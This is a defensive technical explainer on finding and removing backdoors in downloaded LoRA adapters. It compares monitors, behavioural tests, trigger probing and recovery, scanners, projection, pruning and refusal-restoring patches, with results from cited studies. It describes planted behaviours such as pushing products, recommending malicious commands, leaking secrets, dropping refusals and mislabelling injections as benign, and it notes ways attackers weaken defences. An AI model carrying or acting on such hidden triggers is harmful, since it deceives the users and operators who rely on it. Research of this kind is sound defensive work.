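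The right response to an alarm depends on who receives it. A hub can't fairly delete a thousand honest uploads to remove a hundred bad ones, so it would have to use the alarm to choose which adapters to test further. For someone choosing a single adapter, an alarm at the 1% false-alarm rate raises the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to 9%. That is a good reason to pick another adapter or train one, since wrongly rejecting a clean adapter usually does little harm.

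### Blocking prompts instead of rejecting adapters

The monitor described in *LoRAScan* checks each prompt as it arrives rather than judging the adapter itself. It has to run the model, so it can't screen a file before loading it, but it doesn't require a collection of trojaned adapters or knowledge of the trigger.

It relies on the spikes that a trigger causes in the output of A at certain places in the model. At each place where the adapter attaches, the monitor measures how strongly A responds to each token in the prompt. If M is the strongest response and m is the average, the spike score is

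s = M × log(1 + M/m)

When the average response is 2, the score is 12.9 if the strongest response is 8 and 2.7 if it is 3. The score is high only when a few tokens produce a much larger response than the others.

To set up the monitor, the user runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of places where the scores vary least, because a jump is easiest to notice there. The monitor then compares each new prompt's scores with the ordinary ones, averages the result over the chosen places and blocks the prompt if the average is too high. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

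The tests covered 75 backdoored adapters for five older chat models, with five kinds of attack and three planted behaviours. The monitor blocked 98.5% of the 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. The choice of places to monitor made a large difference. Monitoring all of them blocked 81% of triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% blocked 55%.

The monitor blocked 3.4% of clean prompts, far more than the roughly 0.1% its threshold was meant to block. That threshold assumed ordinary scores follow a bell curve, so extreme scores were evidently much more common than a bell curve predicts. The monitor might block even more clean prompts for a specialised adapter if its users' prompts look nothing like the general instructions in the setup. It also needs A as a separate matrix, so it can't be used on an adapter that someone has already merged into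 the base model. Every adapter in the test had a backdoor, so the results don't show whether the pattern of blocked prompts could distinguish a trojaned adapter from a clean one.

If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the monitor will block about 35 of the 1,000, and 34 of those will be harmless. A person could still read that many. The operator could run each blocked prompt in isolation, with the adapter on and then off, and compare the answers for suspicious differences.

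## Testing an adapter's behaviour before use

A user can test an untrusted adapter by running the same prompts with and without it and looking for differences that its advertised skill doesn't explain. In published tests, this worked well when some prompts resembled the trigger, but much less well when none did. Choosing the prompts is therefore the hard part, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

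### Comparing answers with and without the adapter

A tester would try the recipe adapter on prompts that are on its task, close to it and far from it. They would run each prompt through the base model twice, once with the adapter and once without. They would also set the software to choose the most likely token at every step, because otherwise two runs of the same model can differ by chance.

| Prompts | Differences the skill explains | Differences it doesn't explain |
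|---|---|---|
| Cooking notes | Neater layout, clearer steps | A brand or web link that isn't in the notes |
| Shopping lists, restaurant reviews | Some recipe-like formatting | A new opinion about a product |
| Tax questions, arithmetic | Hardly any | A changed answer, an insult or a refusal |

Unexplained changes in behaviour are easiest to notice on prompts unrelated to the adapter's task, where a clean adapter should have little effect. But an attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor will probably choose a trigger that comes up during the task, so most test prompts should cover the task.

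The size of the difference between answers with and without the adapter is a poor guide to whether the adapter is harmful, because a planted jam recommendation changes only a few words of a long recipe, while harmless reformatting can change every line. Software can list the names, links and commands that appear only in the answers with the adapter, so that a person can read a short list instead of hundreds of recipes.

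The model's token probabilities can also reveal a backdoor that doesn't show in the output. Suppose the base model gives "Bramblewick" a one-in-a-million chance at some point in a garden-party recipe, and the adapter raises this to 20%. The model may still write another word, but the jump is hard to explain innocently. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in their trojaned adapters on inputs without the exact trigger. Compared with the clean adapters, the probability of tokens related to the backdoor rose by an average of 3 percentage points in the safety judge and by 26 to 33 points in the chatbot, medical and data-masking adapters. They knew which tokens to check, whereas a tester would have to look through all the tokens whose probability rose sharply, most of which would be harmless on the advertised task.

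The test has to use the exact setup that will be deployed, including the base-model version, the other adapters, the standing instructions and any tools. For example, Ding's paired adapters removed the model's refusals only when both were loaded, and Haryati and Zychlinski's adapter leaked a secret only when the model had access to a command line.

### Scanning with generated prompts

Dong and colleagues measured how often a scan like this would activate their own backdoors. They assumed the tester knew that the attacker was targeting requests for information, but didn't know the trigger. Four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Yi 34B) each wrote 150 requests of this kind. The table shows how many of the 600 answers contained the attacker's keyword.

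| LLaMA model | Ordinary poisoning | POLISHED | FUSION, merged with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.17% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 33B | 0% | 1.0% | 3.67% |

Most of these rates are close to the false trigger rates on ordinary test data, so knowing the kind of prompt helped little. The exception is the 3.67% rate, which represents 22 answers, all to prompts written by Yi, many of which asked for detailed information with supporting evidence and so were close in meaning to the trigger. About 15% of Yi's prompts activated the backdoor, and none of the other 450 prompts did.

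A real tester would find this harder, because Dong and colleagues could search the answers for a keyword they had planted. Someone who doesn't know the keyword has to notice that a link or product name is out of place. Running the same prompts without the adapter makes this easier, since a planted link should appear only in the answer given with the adapter.

### How many prompts a scan needs

If each prompt has a probability p of activating the backdoor, the chance that n prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

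n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is roughly 3/p.

| Prompts that activate the backdoor | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 3.67% | About 80 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.17% | About 1,760 |

The 0.17% figure is very rough because it comes from a single hit in 600 prompts. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9%.

The formula also assumes that every prompt is an independent draw from the same pool. That assumption fails for Dong and colleagues' 22 hits, which were spread unevenly across the four models. Eighty prompts divided evenly among the models would include 20 from Yi, enough for a 95% chance of a hit. Eighty prompts from GPT-4 alone would probably have produced no hits, since none of its 150 did. A tester therefore gains more by collecting prompts from varied sources than by generating thousands with one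 model.

### Why imprecise triggers help the tester

A backdoor that reacts only to its exact trigger is very hard to find by chance. Many trojaned adapters also react to similar inputs, which raises their false trigger rates. Researchers measure these rates on different inputs, so the table lists the inputs with each result. The first four rows come from Chen and colleagues' CBA attack and the last two from Liu and colleagues' *LoRATK*.

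| Trojaned adapter | Inputs counted as untriggered | False trigger rate | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Another topic in place of the trigger | 34.5% | 8 |
| Medical questions | Another topic in place of the trigger | 33.8% | 8 |
| Personal-data masking | Trigger sentence cut short or removed | 18.2% | 15 |
| Safety judge | Trigger sentence cut short or removed | 6.8% | – |
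| Commonsense, planted insults | Part of the trigger present | 4.2% | 70 |
| Commonsense, planted refusals | Part of the trigger present | 3.6% | 82 |

Eight prompts would be enough to catch the two chat adapters only if those prompts resembled the ones in the test. The chatbot's trigger was Joe Biden, and in a related measurement Chen and colleagues replaced him with other public figures, such as Kamala Harris and Henry Kissinger. If they used similar replacements in this test, the backdoor might show up in eight questions about politicians but not in eight about gardening.

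Liu and colleagues' rates are low even though the inputs already contained part of the trigger. A tester would have to guess that part to have even a 4% chance of activating the trojan, and unrelated prompts would probably activate it less often.

The table gives no number of prompts for the safety judge because even the clean version makes the same error on 4.7% of inputs, compared with 6.8% for the trojaned version. Both rates are consistent with a test of 148 inputs, in which the two versions would differ by only three answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, a tester would need to run about 2,000 inputs through each adapter, and testers usually don't have the clean one to compare against.

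Attackers can also measure false triggers and reduce them before publishing an adapter. For the chatbot and the medical adapter, Chen and colleagues' selective merge produced roughly half as many false triggers as training the public adapters further on poisoned data.

### Probing with candidate triggers

Lelle developed a more systematic test for the trojaned injection filter. The tester writes a set of candidate phrases, called probes, and puts each one in front of the same known injections. For each probe, the tester records the share of injections that the filter wrongly labels "benign". Two scores summarise the results:

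mean = average rate across all the probes

gap = highest rate for any probe − mean

A high gap means one phrase has an unusual effect, as with a narrow backdoor. A high mean suggests a backdoor that reacts to many phrases. Lelle used 21 probes: the exact trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority. The table shows results for four of the Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters.

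| Poisoned training examples | Highest rate | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 21 points |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |

The adapter with five poisoned examples scored the same as the clean one, which is the right result because its backdoor didn't work.

#### Detection without the exact trigger

Lelle then tested the scores on 30 trojaned and 4 clean adapters, removing probes to imitate a tester who knew less about the trigger.

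| Probes used | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The test worked without the exact trigger as long as some probes resembled it. Even when no probe contained an RFC citation, it detected every adapter trained on 20 or more poisoned examples. The adapters it missed were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor.

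This relatively good result without RFC citations depended on the trigger. Citations of other standards sometimes set off the stronger backdoors, so the remaining probes still picked up a signal. Lelle's longer trigger had no equivalent to these citations, and the gap failed completely for it when no probe resembled the trigger.

The backdoor in the Llama 3.2 1B adapters reacted to the first word of the trigger, not to the RFC citation. The larger probe set Lelle used for Llama had 25 probes without an RFC citation, and nine of them happened to begin with the same letters as that word, so removing the RFC citations made no difference. This was luck, because a tester can't know in advance which part of a trigger a model will learn. That is another reason to use varied probes.

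#### False alarms

Lelle set the limits just high enough to pass all four clean adapters, so none of them could set off a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way could have up to a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and being flagged.

The limits are also very low. The mean has to stay below about 0.8%, so a clean filter that missed the same one of 60 injections after every probe would fail with a mean of 1.7%. Its gap would be zero, because errors that don't depend on the probe cancel out. The gap is therefore probably the safer score for comparing filters of different quality.

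Lelle's results for other base models are a fairer test of the limits. Without any adjustment, the limits flagged all six trojaned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and all three for Llama 3.2 1B, including one whose backdoor worked only about 30% of the time. They also passed the one clean adapter for each model. Lelle's weight statistics didn't transfer like this, so probing looks more portable. But two clean adapters are still far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

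The method also suits this filter especially well. The filter has only two answers, so an attack can only make it label an injection "benign". With a chatbot, the tester would have to decide what counts as a suspicious answer before calculating either score.

### Why perplexity is a weak signal

Some testers might hope that a trojaned adapter would make the model's writing slightly odd and so raise its perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

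exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

Liu and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 7.88 with their clean commonsense adapters and 8.16 after merging in a backdoor. A tester would see this 3.6% increase only by comparing the trojaned adapter with its clean original.

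Perplexity is even less useful for judging a single answer, because it varies a lot from one text to another. If the perplexity of individual answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would catch 56% of the trojaned model's answers but also flag 44% of the clean model's. A higher cut-off would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the trojaned model's answers.

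Perplexity can also help find odd text in prompts that might be a trigger. A filter called ONION flags words that make a prompt much harder to predict. On Chen and colleagues' adapters, it accepted every clean input but caught only 5% of triggered inputs for the safety judge, 3% for the data-masking adapter and none for the chatbot or medical adapter. ONION can find an isolated rare word, but these triggers were complete, fluent sentences or ordinary topics.

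Chen and colleagues asked 34 students to pick the triggered input out of five by how natural it sounded. For the data-masking adapter, whose trigger was a sentence that didn't fit the surrounding text, the students were right 97% of the time. This fell to 44% after the researchers rewrote the trigger to fit. For topic triggers, the students did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Reading logged prompts may therefore expose a trigger that doesn't fit its context, but only after somebody has used that trigger.

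### Searching for the trigger

A tester can use trigger recovery, in which a program searches for a phrase that changes the model's behaviour, instead of guessing phrases. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, used it on image classifiers by searching for a small change that pushes many different images into the same category.

For a language model, the program starts with a few arbitrary tokens and a suspect output, such as a refusal. It uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make that output more likely, tests the most promising ones and repeats. If the final phrase produces that output on many prompts with the adapter on but not with it off, the adapter is probably responsible. Testing with the adapter off matters because these searches can also find strings that confuse the base model without any backdoor.

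A program searching for a trigger can't try every possibility, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of five tokens. It has to build on partial successes, which occur when a backdoor reacts weakly to phrases similar to its trigger. Dong and colleagues suggest that a tester could recover their trigger by repeatedly refining the prompts that got hits, and Lelle recommends gradient-based search when no probe resembles the trigger. The tester still has to choose a suspect output to search for, which is easy for a filter with two labels but hard for a chatbot that might recommend any product.

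Another approach looks for unusual behaviour inside the model without recovering the trigger. LLMScan, a general scanner from 2025, changes parts of the model's computation and measures how the output responds. A classifier then uses these measurements to decide whether the model is trojaned. Chen and colleagues tested it on LoRA adapters:

| Adapter | Accuracy on further-trained adapters | Accuracy on CBA adapters |
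|---|---|---|
| Personal-data masking | 93% | 79% |
| Safety judge | 84% | 71% |
| Chatbot | 68% | 59% |
| Medical questions | 49% | 49% |

The scanner did about as well on the medical adapter as guessing, which would give about 50%. It did worst on the two adapters with topic triggers, which ONION also missed completely and people couldn't spot. But those two had the highest false trigger rates under CBA, so testing an adapter with questions on related topics might work better than either scanner.

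### What a clean result means

A clean result is good evidence against problems that affect most inputs, such as a general loss of refusals, and fairly good evidence against a broad backdoor if the tester has covered neighbouring topics. For narrower triggers, the value of a clean result depends on how the trigger would reach the model.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from its own logs through an adapter and finds nothing suspicious. It can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such prompts activate a backdoor, provided it would have recognised the planted behaviour. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a day could still have up to 30 incidents a day. The 0.3% limit applies only to users who trigger the backdoor by accident. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it every time, so testing even a million logged prompts without finding a problem would not protect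 an injection filter or a public chatbot from that attacker.

How much a clean result should reassure a user also depends on what share of trojaned adapters the test catches. If one adapter in 1,000 is trojaned and the test catches half of them, a clean result lowers the chance of a trojan to about one in 2,000. If the test catches 90%, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

A tester can estimate how often a test catches trojaned adapters by asking a colleague to train several in private, each with a different trigger and planted behaviour, and mix them with clean ones. If the test finds only 6 of 20 trojaned adapters, a clean result on a stranger's adapter means little. Finding all 20 would be more reassuring, although a real attacker may use a kind of trigger that the colleague didn't think of.

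## Removing a suspected backdoor by projection and pruning

A user who suspects an adapter but still wants the skill it adds can try to remove the backdoor by editing the weights. Most methods delete a few directions from the adapter's weight changes, and the fastest take seconds. In one set of tests, deleting a single direction from each matrix cut a backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to zero. The same edit failed on one model and on some kinds of trigger, and it removed much of what a clean adapter had learned.

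### Projection on a small matrix

Projection removes from a weight matrix everything that lies along a chosen direction. If u is an output direction of length one, projection replaces the matrix M with

M′ = M − u(uᵀM) = (I − uuᵀ)M

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Suppose the recipe adapter's change to one layer is this matrix, written row by row:

M = [[3, 1], [0, 1]]

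The first input number is 1 when the notes mention a picnic, and the second is 1 for ordinary cooking notes. The first output number pushes the model towards Bramblewick jam, and the second pushes it towards a neat layout. M turns a picnic alone, (1, 0), into (3, 0), which is a strong push towards jam. It turns ordinary notes, (0, 1), into (1, 1), which is a weaker push towards jam and an equal push towards a neat layout.

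Removing the output direction (1, 0) sets the first row to zero:

M′ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

The picnic input now produces (0, 0), so the backdoor is gone. But ordinary notes produce (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), because projection removes everything the adapter did along the deleted direction, including anything useful. If the first output direction also helped the model name ingredients, the adapter no longer provides that help.

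### Why a backdoor has to lie in the columns of B

An adapter can move a layer's output only along a mix of r fixed directions, which are the columns of B:

BAx = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aᵣbᵣ

Here a₁ to aᵣ are the numbers that A computes from the input, and b₁ to bᵣ are the columns of B. The column space of B is the set of all weighted sums of these columns.

An adapter's low rank makes the search for directions to remove much easier. In the smallest model Fu and Gao tested, layer outputs are often 896 numbers wide, but a rank-8 adapter can only move them within an 8-dimensional subspace. A random direction in the full space overlaps with that subspace by less than 1% on average. When Fu and Gao removed random directions, the backdoor worked as well as before.

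Removing the whole column space of B sets B to zero, so BA is also zero and the model reverts to the base model. Fu and Gao did this to all their poisoned adapters, and the attack success rate fell to zero for every one. Removing the whole column space has the same effect as switching the adapter off, so a removal method is useful only if it keeps more of the adapter's skill than that. This argument doesn't cover any whole layers shipped with the adapter.

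### Finding one direction in each matrix

Fu and Gao look for the direction along which the adapter's output changes most when someone adds a phrase to the prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 12 ordinary instructions through the model, then run them again with each of six short phrases added. This makes 84 prompts.
2. At every matrix the adapter changes, record the adapter's average output for each prompt. Subtract the output without the phrase from the output with it, which gives 72 differences.
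3. Subtract the average difference from each one, then use a singular value decomposition to find the direction u along which the differences vary most.
4. Replace B with B − u(uᵀB). Leave A and the base model alone.

Fu and Gao tested the method on an adapter for Qwen 2.5 0.5B whose backdoor made the model recommend a malicious command. They used 12 instructions with 20 different phrases, only one of which was the exact trigger. The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to zero. On a laptop graphics card, running the method's prompts took 3.8 seconds and its remaining steps took 1.0 second.

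The method had used those same 12 instructions to find its directions, so a test on 50 new instructions is more convincing. In that test, the rate fell from 70.3% to zero out of 1,000 attempts. These figures apply to the adapter immediately after the edit, and later training can bring the backdoor back.

Each matrix needs its own direction. When Fu and Gao removed one shared direction from all matrices of the same output size, the success rate fell only to 24.2%. But removing one direction per matrix was enough to stop two backdoors in an adapter they trained to produce a malicious command on one trigger and a Chinese sales message on another. They suggest that the direction switches the model from normal replies to memorised ones, whatever the memorised text is.

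#### Why harmless phrases work as probes

The phrases in the first step don't have to include the trigger. Fu and Gao tried polite endings such as "thank you" on an adapter with three triggers. The attack success rate on those triggers fell from 94% to zero, as it did when the phrases included the real triggers.

This works because B amplifies some directions more than others. Suppose A produces two numbers, and B multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, then adds the results along directions u₁ and u₂ respectively. Suppose also that a set of polite phrases changes both numbers independently and by similar amounts. After B, the changes are 1.5 times as large along u₁ as along u₂, so the decomposition picks u₁. Almost any phrase that changes A's output will reveal B's strongest direction.

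In the adapter from the first test, the median cosine between the direction found with polite phrases and B's strongest direction was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. When the phrases included the real trigger, the median was 0.88. The method therefore mostly finds the adapter's strongest direction, and it removes the backdoor when the backdoor depends on that direction.

#### Where one direction is not enough

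| Base model | Success with exact trigger, before | Average over 20 phrases, before | Average over 20 phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 12.9% | 0% |
| InternLM 2.5 1.8B | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Spark-X2.6 4B | 100% | 17.5% | 16.2% |

A backdoor that reacted only to the exact trigger would average 5% over the 20 phrases, so several of these backdoors were quite narrow. The edit removed them anyway, except on Spark-X2.6 4B, where the exact trigger still worked every time.

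Fu and Gao think this adapter's backdoor is spread across all eight of its channels, because they had to shrink B to 30% of its size before the trigger stopped working. At 50%, the trigger still worked a quarter of the time. This evidence is indirect, since shrinking an adapter far enough will disable any backdoor.

How well removal worked also depended on the kind of trigger. Removing one direction, found using polite phrases, stopped backdoors triggered by natural business phrases. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 100% to 54%. Removing six directions from both the B and A matrices brought it to zero, but left the adapter with at most two of its eight directions.

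Editing only some layers can make the backdoor more effective. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, projecting the last third of the layers was enough to stop the backdoor, but projecting only the first third raised its success rate from 60% to 69%. Fu and Gao suggest that changes to early layers disturb the model's ordinary behaviour, while the later layers can still produce the memorised text.

#### What happens to the skill

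The clearest test of damage used an adapter with no backdoor, which Fu and Gao had trained to give short answers. Its answers averaged 56 characters, compared with the base model's 141. After the edit, they averaged 119, about three quarters of the way back to the base model. The method removes the strongest direction whether or not it contains a backdoor, so Fu and Gao recommend testing an adapter's behaviour first and cleaning only suspicious ones.

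The damage to the main poisoned adapter is harder to judge. After the edit, its perplexity on ordinary reference answers was 23.3, only slightly better than 24.6 with the adapter switched off. A clean adapter trained on 1,000 ordinary examples reached 6.1. The comparison omits the poisoned adapter's perplexity before the edit, so we can't tell whether projection removed most of its skill or it had never learned much. The model also scored about the same as the base model on 300 multiple-choice questions, but these tested general arithmetic, logic and code, so they are weak evidence about performance on the adapter's own task.

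### Projecting on both sides

The projection above removes a direction from the adapter's output. A second projection can remove the adapter's response to a direction in its input. If the matrix in the example were [[3, 1], [2, 1]], a picnic would also affect the layout. Removing the output direction (1, 0) would leave [[0, 0], [2, 1]], so a picnic would still affect the layout. Removing the input direction (1, 0) as well would set the first column to zero and leave [[0, 0], [0, 1]].

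Li and Kim use this approach in *Backdoor purification for LoRA-tuned LLMs via null-space projection* (2026). Fu and Gao give the formula as

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

where U contains the output directions to remove and V the input directions. Fu and Gao reproduced the method in two ways. In one, they took both directions from the strongest part of the weight change, and in the other from the differences that added phrases cause. Both versions cut the success rate to zero on 12 prompts, although a true rate as high as 22% could still produce no successes in a sample that small. Fu and Gao did not report how either version affected the adapter's task.

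In the first version, the second projection removes nothing more, because the strongest part has one output direction and one input direction, and removing either removes the whole part. Two-sided projection removes more than one-sided projection only when the two directions come from separate measurements.

In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that removing the poisoned changes to attention did not disable the backdoor. This fits Fu and Gao's results, where projecting only the feed-forward matrices cut the success rate to zero, while projecting only the attention matrices left it at 46%. Part of the feed-forward edit's advantage came from its size, since it changed much more of the adapter. When Fu and Gao limited both edits to the same total size, the feed-forward edit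 left the success rate at 30%.

### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

A company that has caught someone using a trigger can measure the backdoor's direction. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) average the model's activations over its answers to prompts with the trigger, then subtract the average for prompts without the trigger. The difference is the backdoor's direction, which they remove from the layers' output matrices. This edit changes the base weights as well as the adapter's, so it produces a new model rather than a cleaned adapter file.

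Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on a Gemma 3 4B model backdoored to insult the user, removing the backdoor's direction cut the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points.

The NEEDLE method removes the part of a matrix's output that lies along the backdoor direction without changing the part along the refusal directions. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a matrix writes the vector (3, 1). The component along b is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ordinary projection subtracts 2.6b and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which cuts the refusal component from 3 to 1.44. NEEDLE keeps the refusal component at 3 and changes only the second number, leaving (3, −2.25). This vector also has no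 component along b, since 3 × 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.8 = 0. NEEDLE has to change the vector more than ordinary projection does, and the change grows as the two directions overlap more.

With four refusal directions protected, harmful answers in the insult test rose by 6 points instead of 14. Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3 4B, and scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. It did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, with success rates of up to 15.5%, because the backdoor and the protected directions are then hard to separate. Fine-tuning on clean examples left average success rates of 69% and 65%.

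Fu and Gao report a much weaker result for NEEDLE on a LoRA adapter, where 33.5% of attacks still succeeded. This isn't a direct test of NEEDLE, because they protected the main direction of the adapter's ordinary output instead of the refusal directions. At rank 8, that direction overlapped heavily with the backdoor, so protecting it also preserved much of the backdoor. Their result does show that a small adapter has little room to separate ordinary output from a backdoor.

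A defender can sometimes recover the trigger from the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the researchers removed the backdoor with an edit along one direction, built from a recovered trigger word. All the alternatives they tried failed.

### Comparing the adapter with a clean reference

A clean reference can help separate the backdoor from the skill. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. The poisoned part was a small module connecting the image encoder to the language model. Although this module isn't a LoRA adapter, a user who downloads it faces the same problem.

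One study compared the five strongest input directions in a poisoned module's weight changes with those in a clean one's. Most of the poisoned module's directions were within 30° of a clean direction, but in all six attacks tested, one was more than 70° away. Removing that direction stopped the backdoor. The singular values of the clean and poisoned modules were almost identical, so screening by singular values alone would probably have missed these backdoors.

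A user won't have a clean copy of the module, but Yang and colleagues found that an approximate one is enough. They fine-tuned the original module for 2 to 16 steps on a small set of clean examples, then used the result as a reference and removed any direction in the suspect module that was more than 50° from it. Attack success fell to nearly zero, and performance on ordinary images held up. Unlike Fu and Gao's method, this one provides a basis for keeping a clean module's strongest direction, since the reference should contain it too. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on LoRA adapters for text.

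### Truncation and pruning

Singular-value truncation deletes the component of the weight change with the largest singular value. It needs no prompts, but the choice of component doesn't depend on what the component does. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Fu and Gao found that deleting one component stopped the backdoor but left the model with a perplexity of 31.2, worse than with no adapter.

Pruning removes whole components of a network. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method for image classifiers, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains. The theory is that a backdoor uses neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. Adversarial neuron pruning, from 2021, disturbs neurons to find the ones most sensitive to a backdoor, then removes them. Fu and Gao adapted both methods to remove channels from an adapter.

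Channels are an awkward unit for pruning a backdoor. Different pairs of A and B can produce the same BA, so a backdoor that depends on one direction can be spread over several channels. After one of the eight channels was removed, the backdoor still succeeded 49% of the time with Fine-Pruning and 29% with adversarial pruning. Fine-Pruning had to remove four channels to bring the rate to zero, and adversarial pruning had to remove two.

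Fu and Gao found those numbers by testing with triggered prompts, so a user who doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test. This backdoor was also fairly fragile, since removing two channels at random cut its success rate from 60% to 5%.

Pruning did preserve skill well. Fu and Gao trained another adapter to begin every answer with a fixed heading, which the base model never does, and checked 50 answers after each treatment:

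| Treatment | Answers with the correct heading | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| Projection, one direction | 86% | 0% |
| Fine-Pruning, four channels | 94% | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, two channels | 98% | 4.6% |
| Adapter switched off | 0% | 0% |

Projection and Fine-Pruning differ by only four answers, which could be chance. All three edits preserved most of this simple skill, so projection doesn't always reduce performance as much as it did in the clean adapter.

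Pruning worked much less well on larger models. When Huo and colleagues tried a version of Fine-Pruning on their backdoored maths adapters, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 77% to 80% on Llama 3 8B and fell from 78% to 76% on Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues found a possible reason in their image models, where Fine-Pruning and adversarial pruning both left at least 93% of the weight change along the backdoor's directions.

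### Restoring refusals

Some methods try to restore a model's refusals without looking for a backdoor. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, wanted to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals, whether or not anyone had poisoned the data. They subtract a model's original weights from those of its chat version:

V = W(chat) − W(original)

V contains the directions in which training for chat and safety moved the weights. Safe LoRA projects the adapter's changes onto those directions, which keeps the parts that lie along them and removes the rest, the opposite of what Fu and Gao do.

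Projecting every layer would remove much of the adapter's skill, so Safe LoRA edits only the layers where projection makes a large difference. If an adapter's change is (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0), the projected change is (3, 0), and the cosine between the original and projected changes is 0.6. Safe LoRA would replace the change with (3, 0) if the threshold were 0.7, but would keep (3, 4) if it were 0.5. A good balance between safety and skill required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

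Safe LoRA needs no training data, only the two official versions of the model. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and applied Safe LoRA, the model's answers to harmful requests averaged 1.06 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The tests covered general loss of refusals, not hidden triggers. A backdoor that recommends jam has no particular connection to V, so projection would remove it only by accident. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses subspaces to protect refusals, but does so during fine-tuning, which doesn't help someone who downloads a finished adapter.

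#### LoRA-Patch

Huo and colleagues designed LoRA-Patch for downloaded adapters with backdoors. It leaves all the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal values as it runs. Using harmful and harmless prompts, the user measures the refusal direction in each of the last eight layers, once with the adapter and once without. The patch then changes the layer's output h to

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

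where b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction at right angles to b, both scaled to length one. Building the patch took less than 20 seconds for every adapter tested, and 14.8 seconds on Llama 3 8B.

The table shows averages over five kinds of backdoor, with the task score before and after.

| Model and task | Attack success, before | After | Task accuracy, before | After |
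|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, commonsense | 73.5% | 42.0% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 75.4% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 78.6% | 71.1% | 80.2% | 79.9% |

The patch preserved the adapters' skills but often left the backdoors working. At best, it cut the attack success rate by about half. Its harmless prompts were maths problems, and replacing them with general instructions cut the attack success rate for Llama 3 maths further, from 39% to 23%, with no loss of accuracy. The choice of layers had an even larger effect. Patching the middle layers cut the attack success rate to zero in the two attacks tested, but the model then got every maths problem wrong.

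Fu and Gao report that their own version of LoRA-Patch, which deletes the backdoor's direction from B and strengthens a clean one, cut attack success to 0.1%. That figure doesn't apply to the patch that Huo and colleagues designed.

LoRA-Patch strengthens refusals by the same shift on every input, but it doesn't remove the link between trigger and behaviour. All five attacks made the model comply with harmful requests, which stronger refusals can counter. There is little reason to expect the patch to stop an adapter that uploads passwords or labels a malicious message "benign". An attacker can also weaken the patch by training the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's. Against adapters trained this way, the patch lowered attack success by a relative average of 22%, compared with 56% otherwise.

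### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the user needs | Main damage or weakness in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Gao's projection | 12 prompts and a few phrases | Also strips clean adapters; failed on Spark-X2.6 4B |
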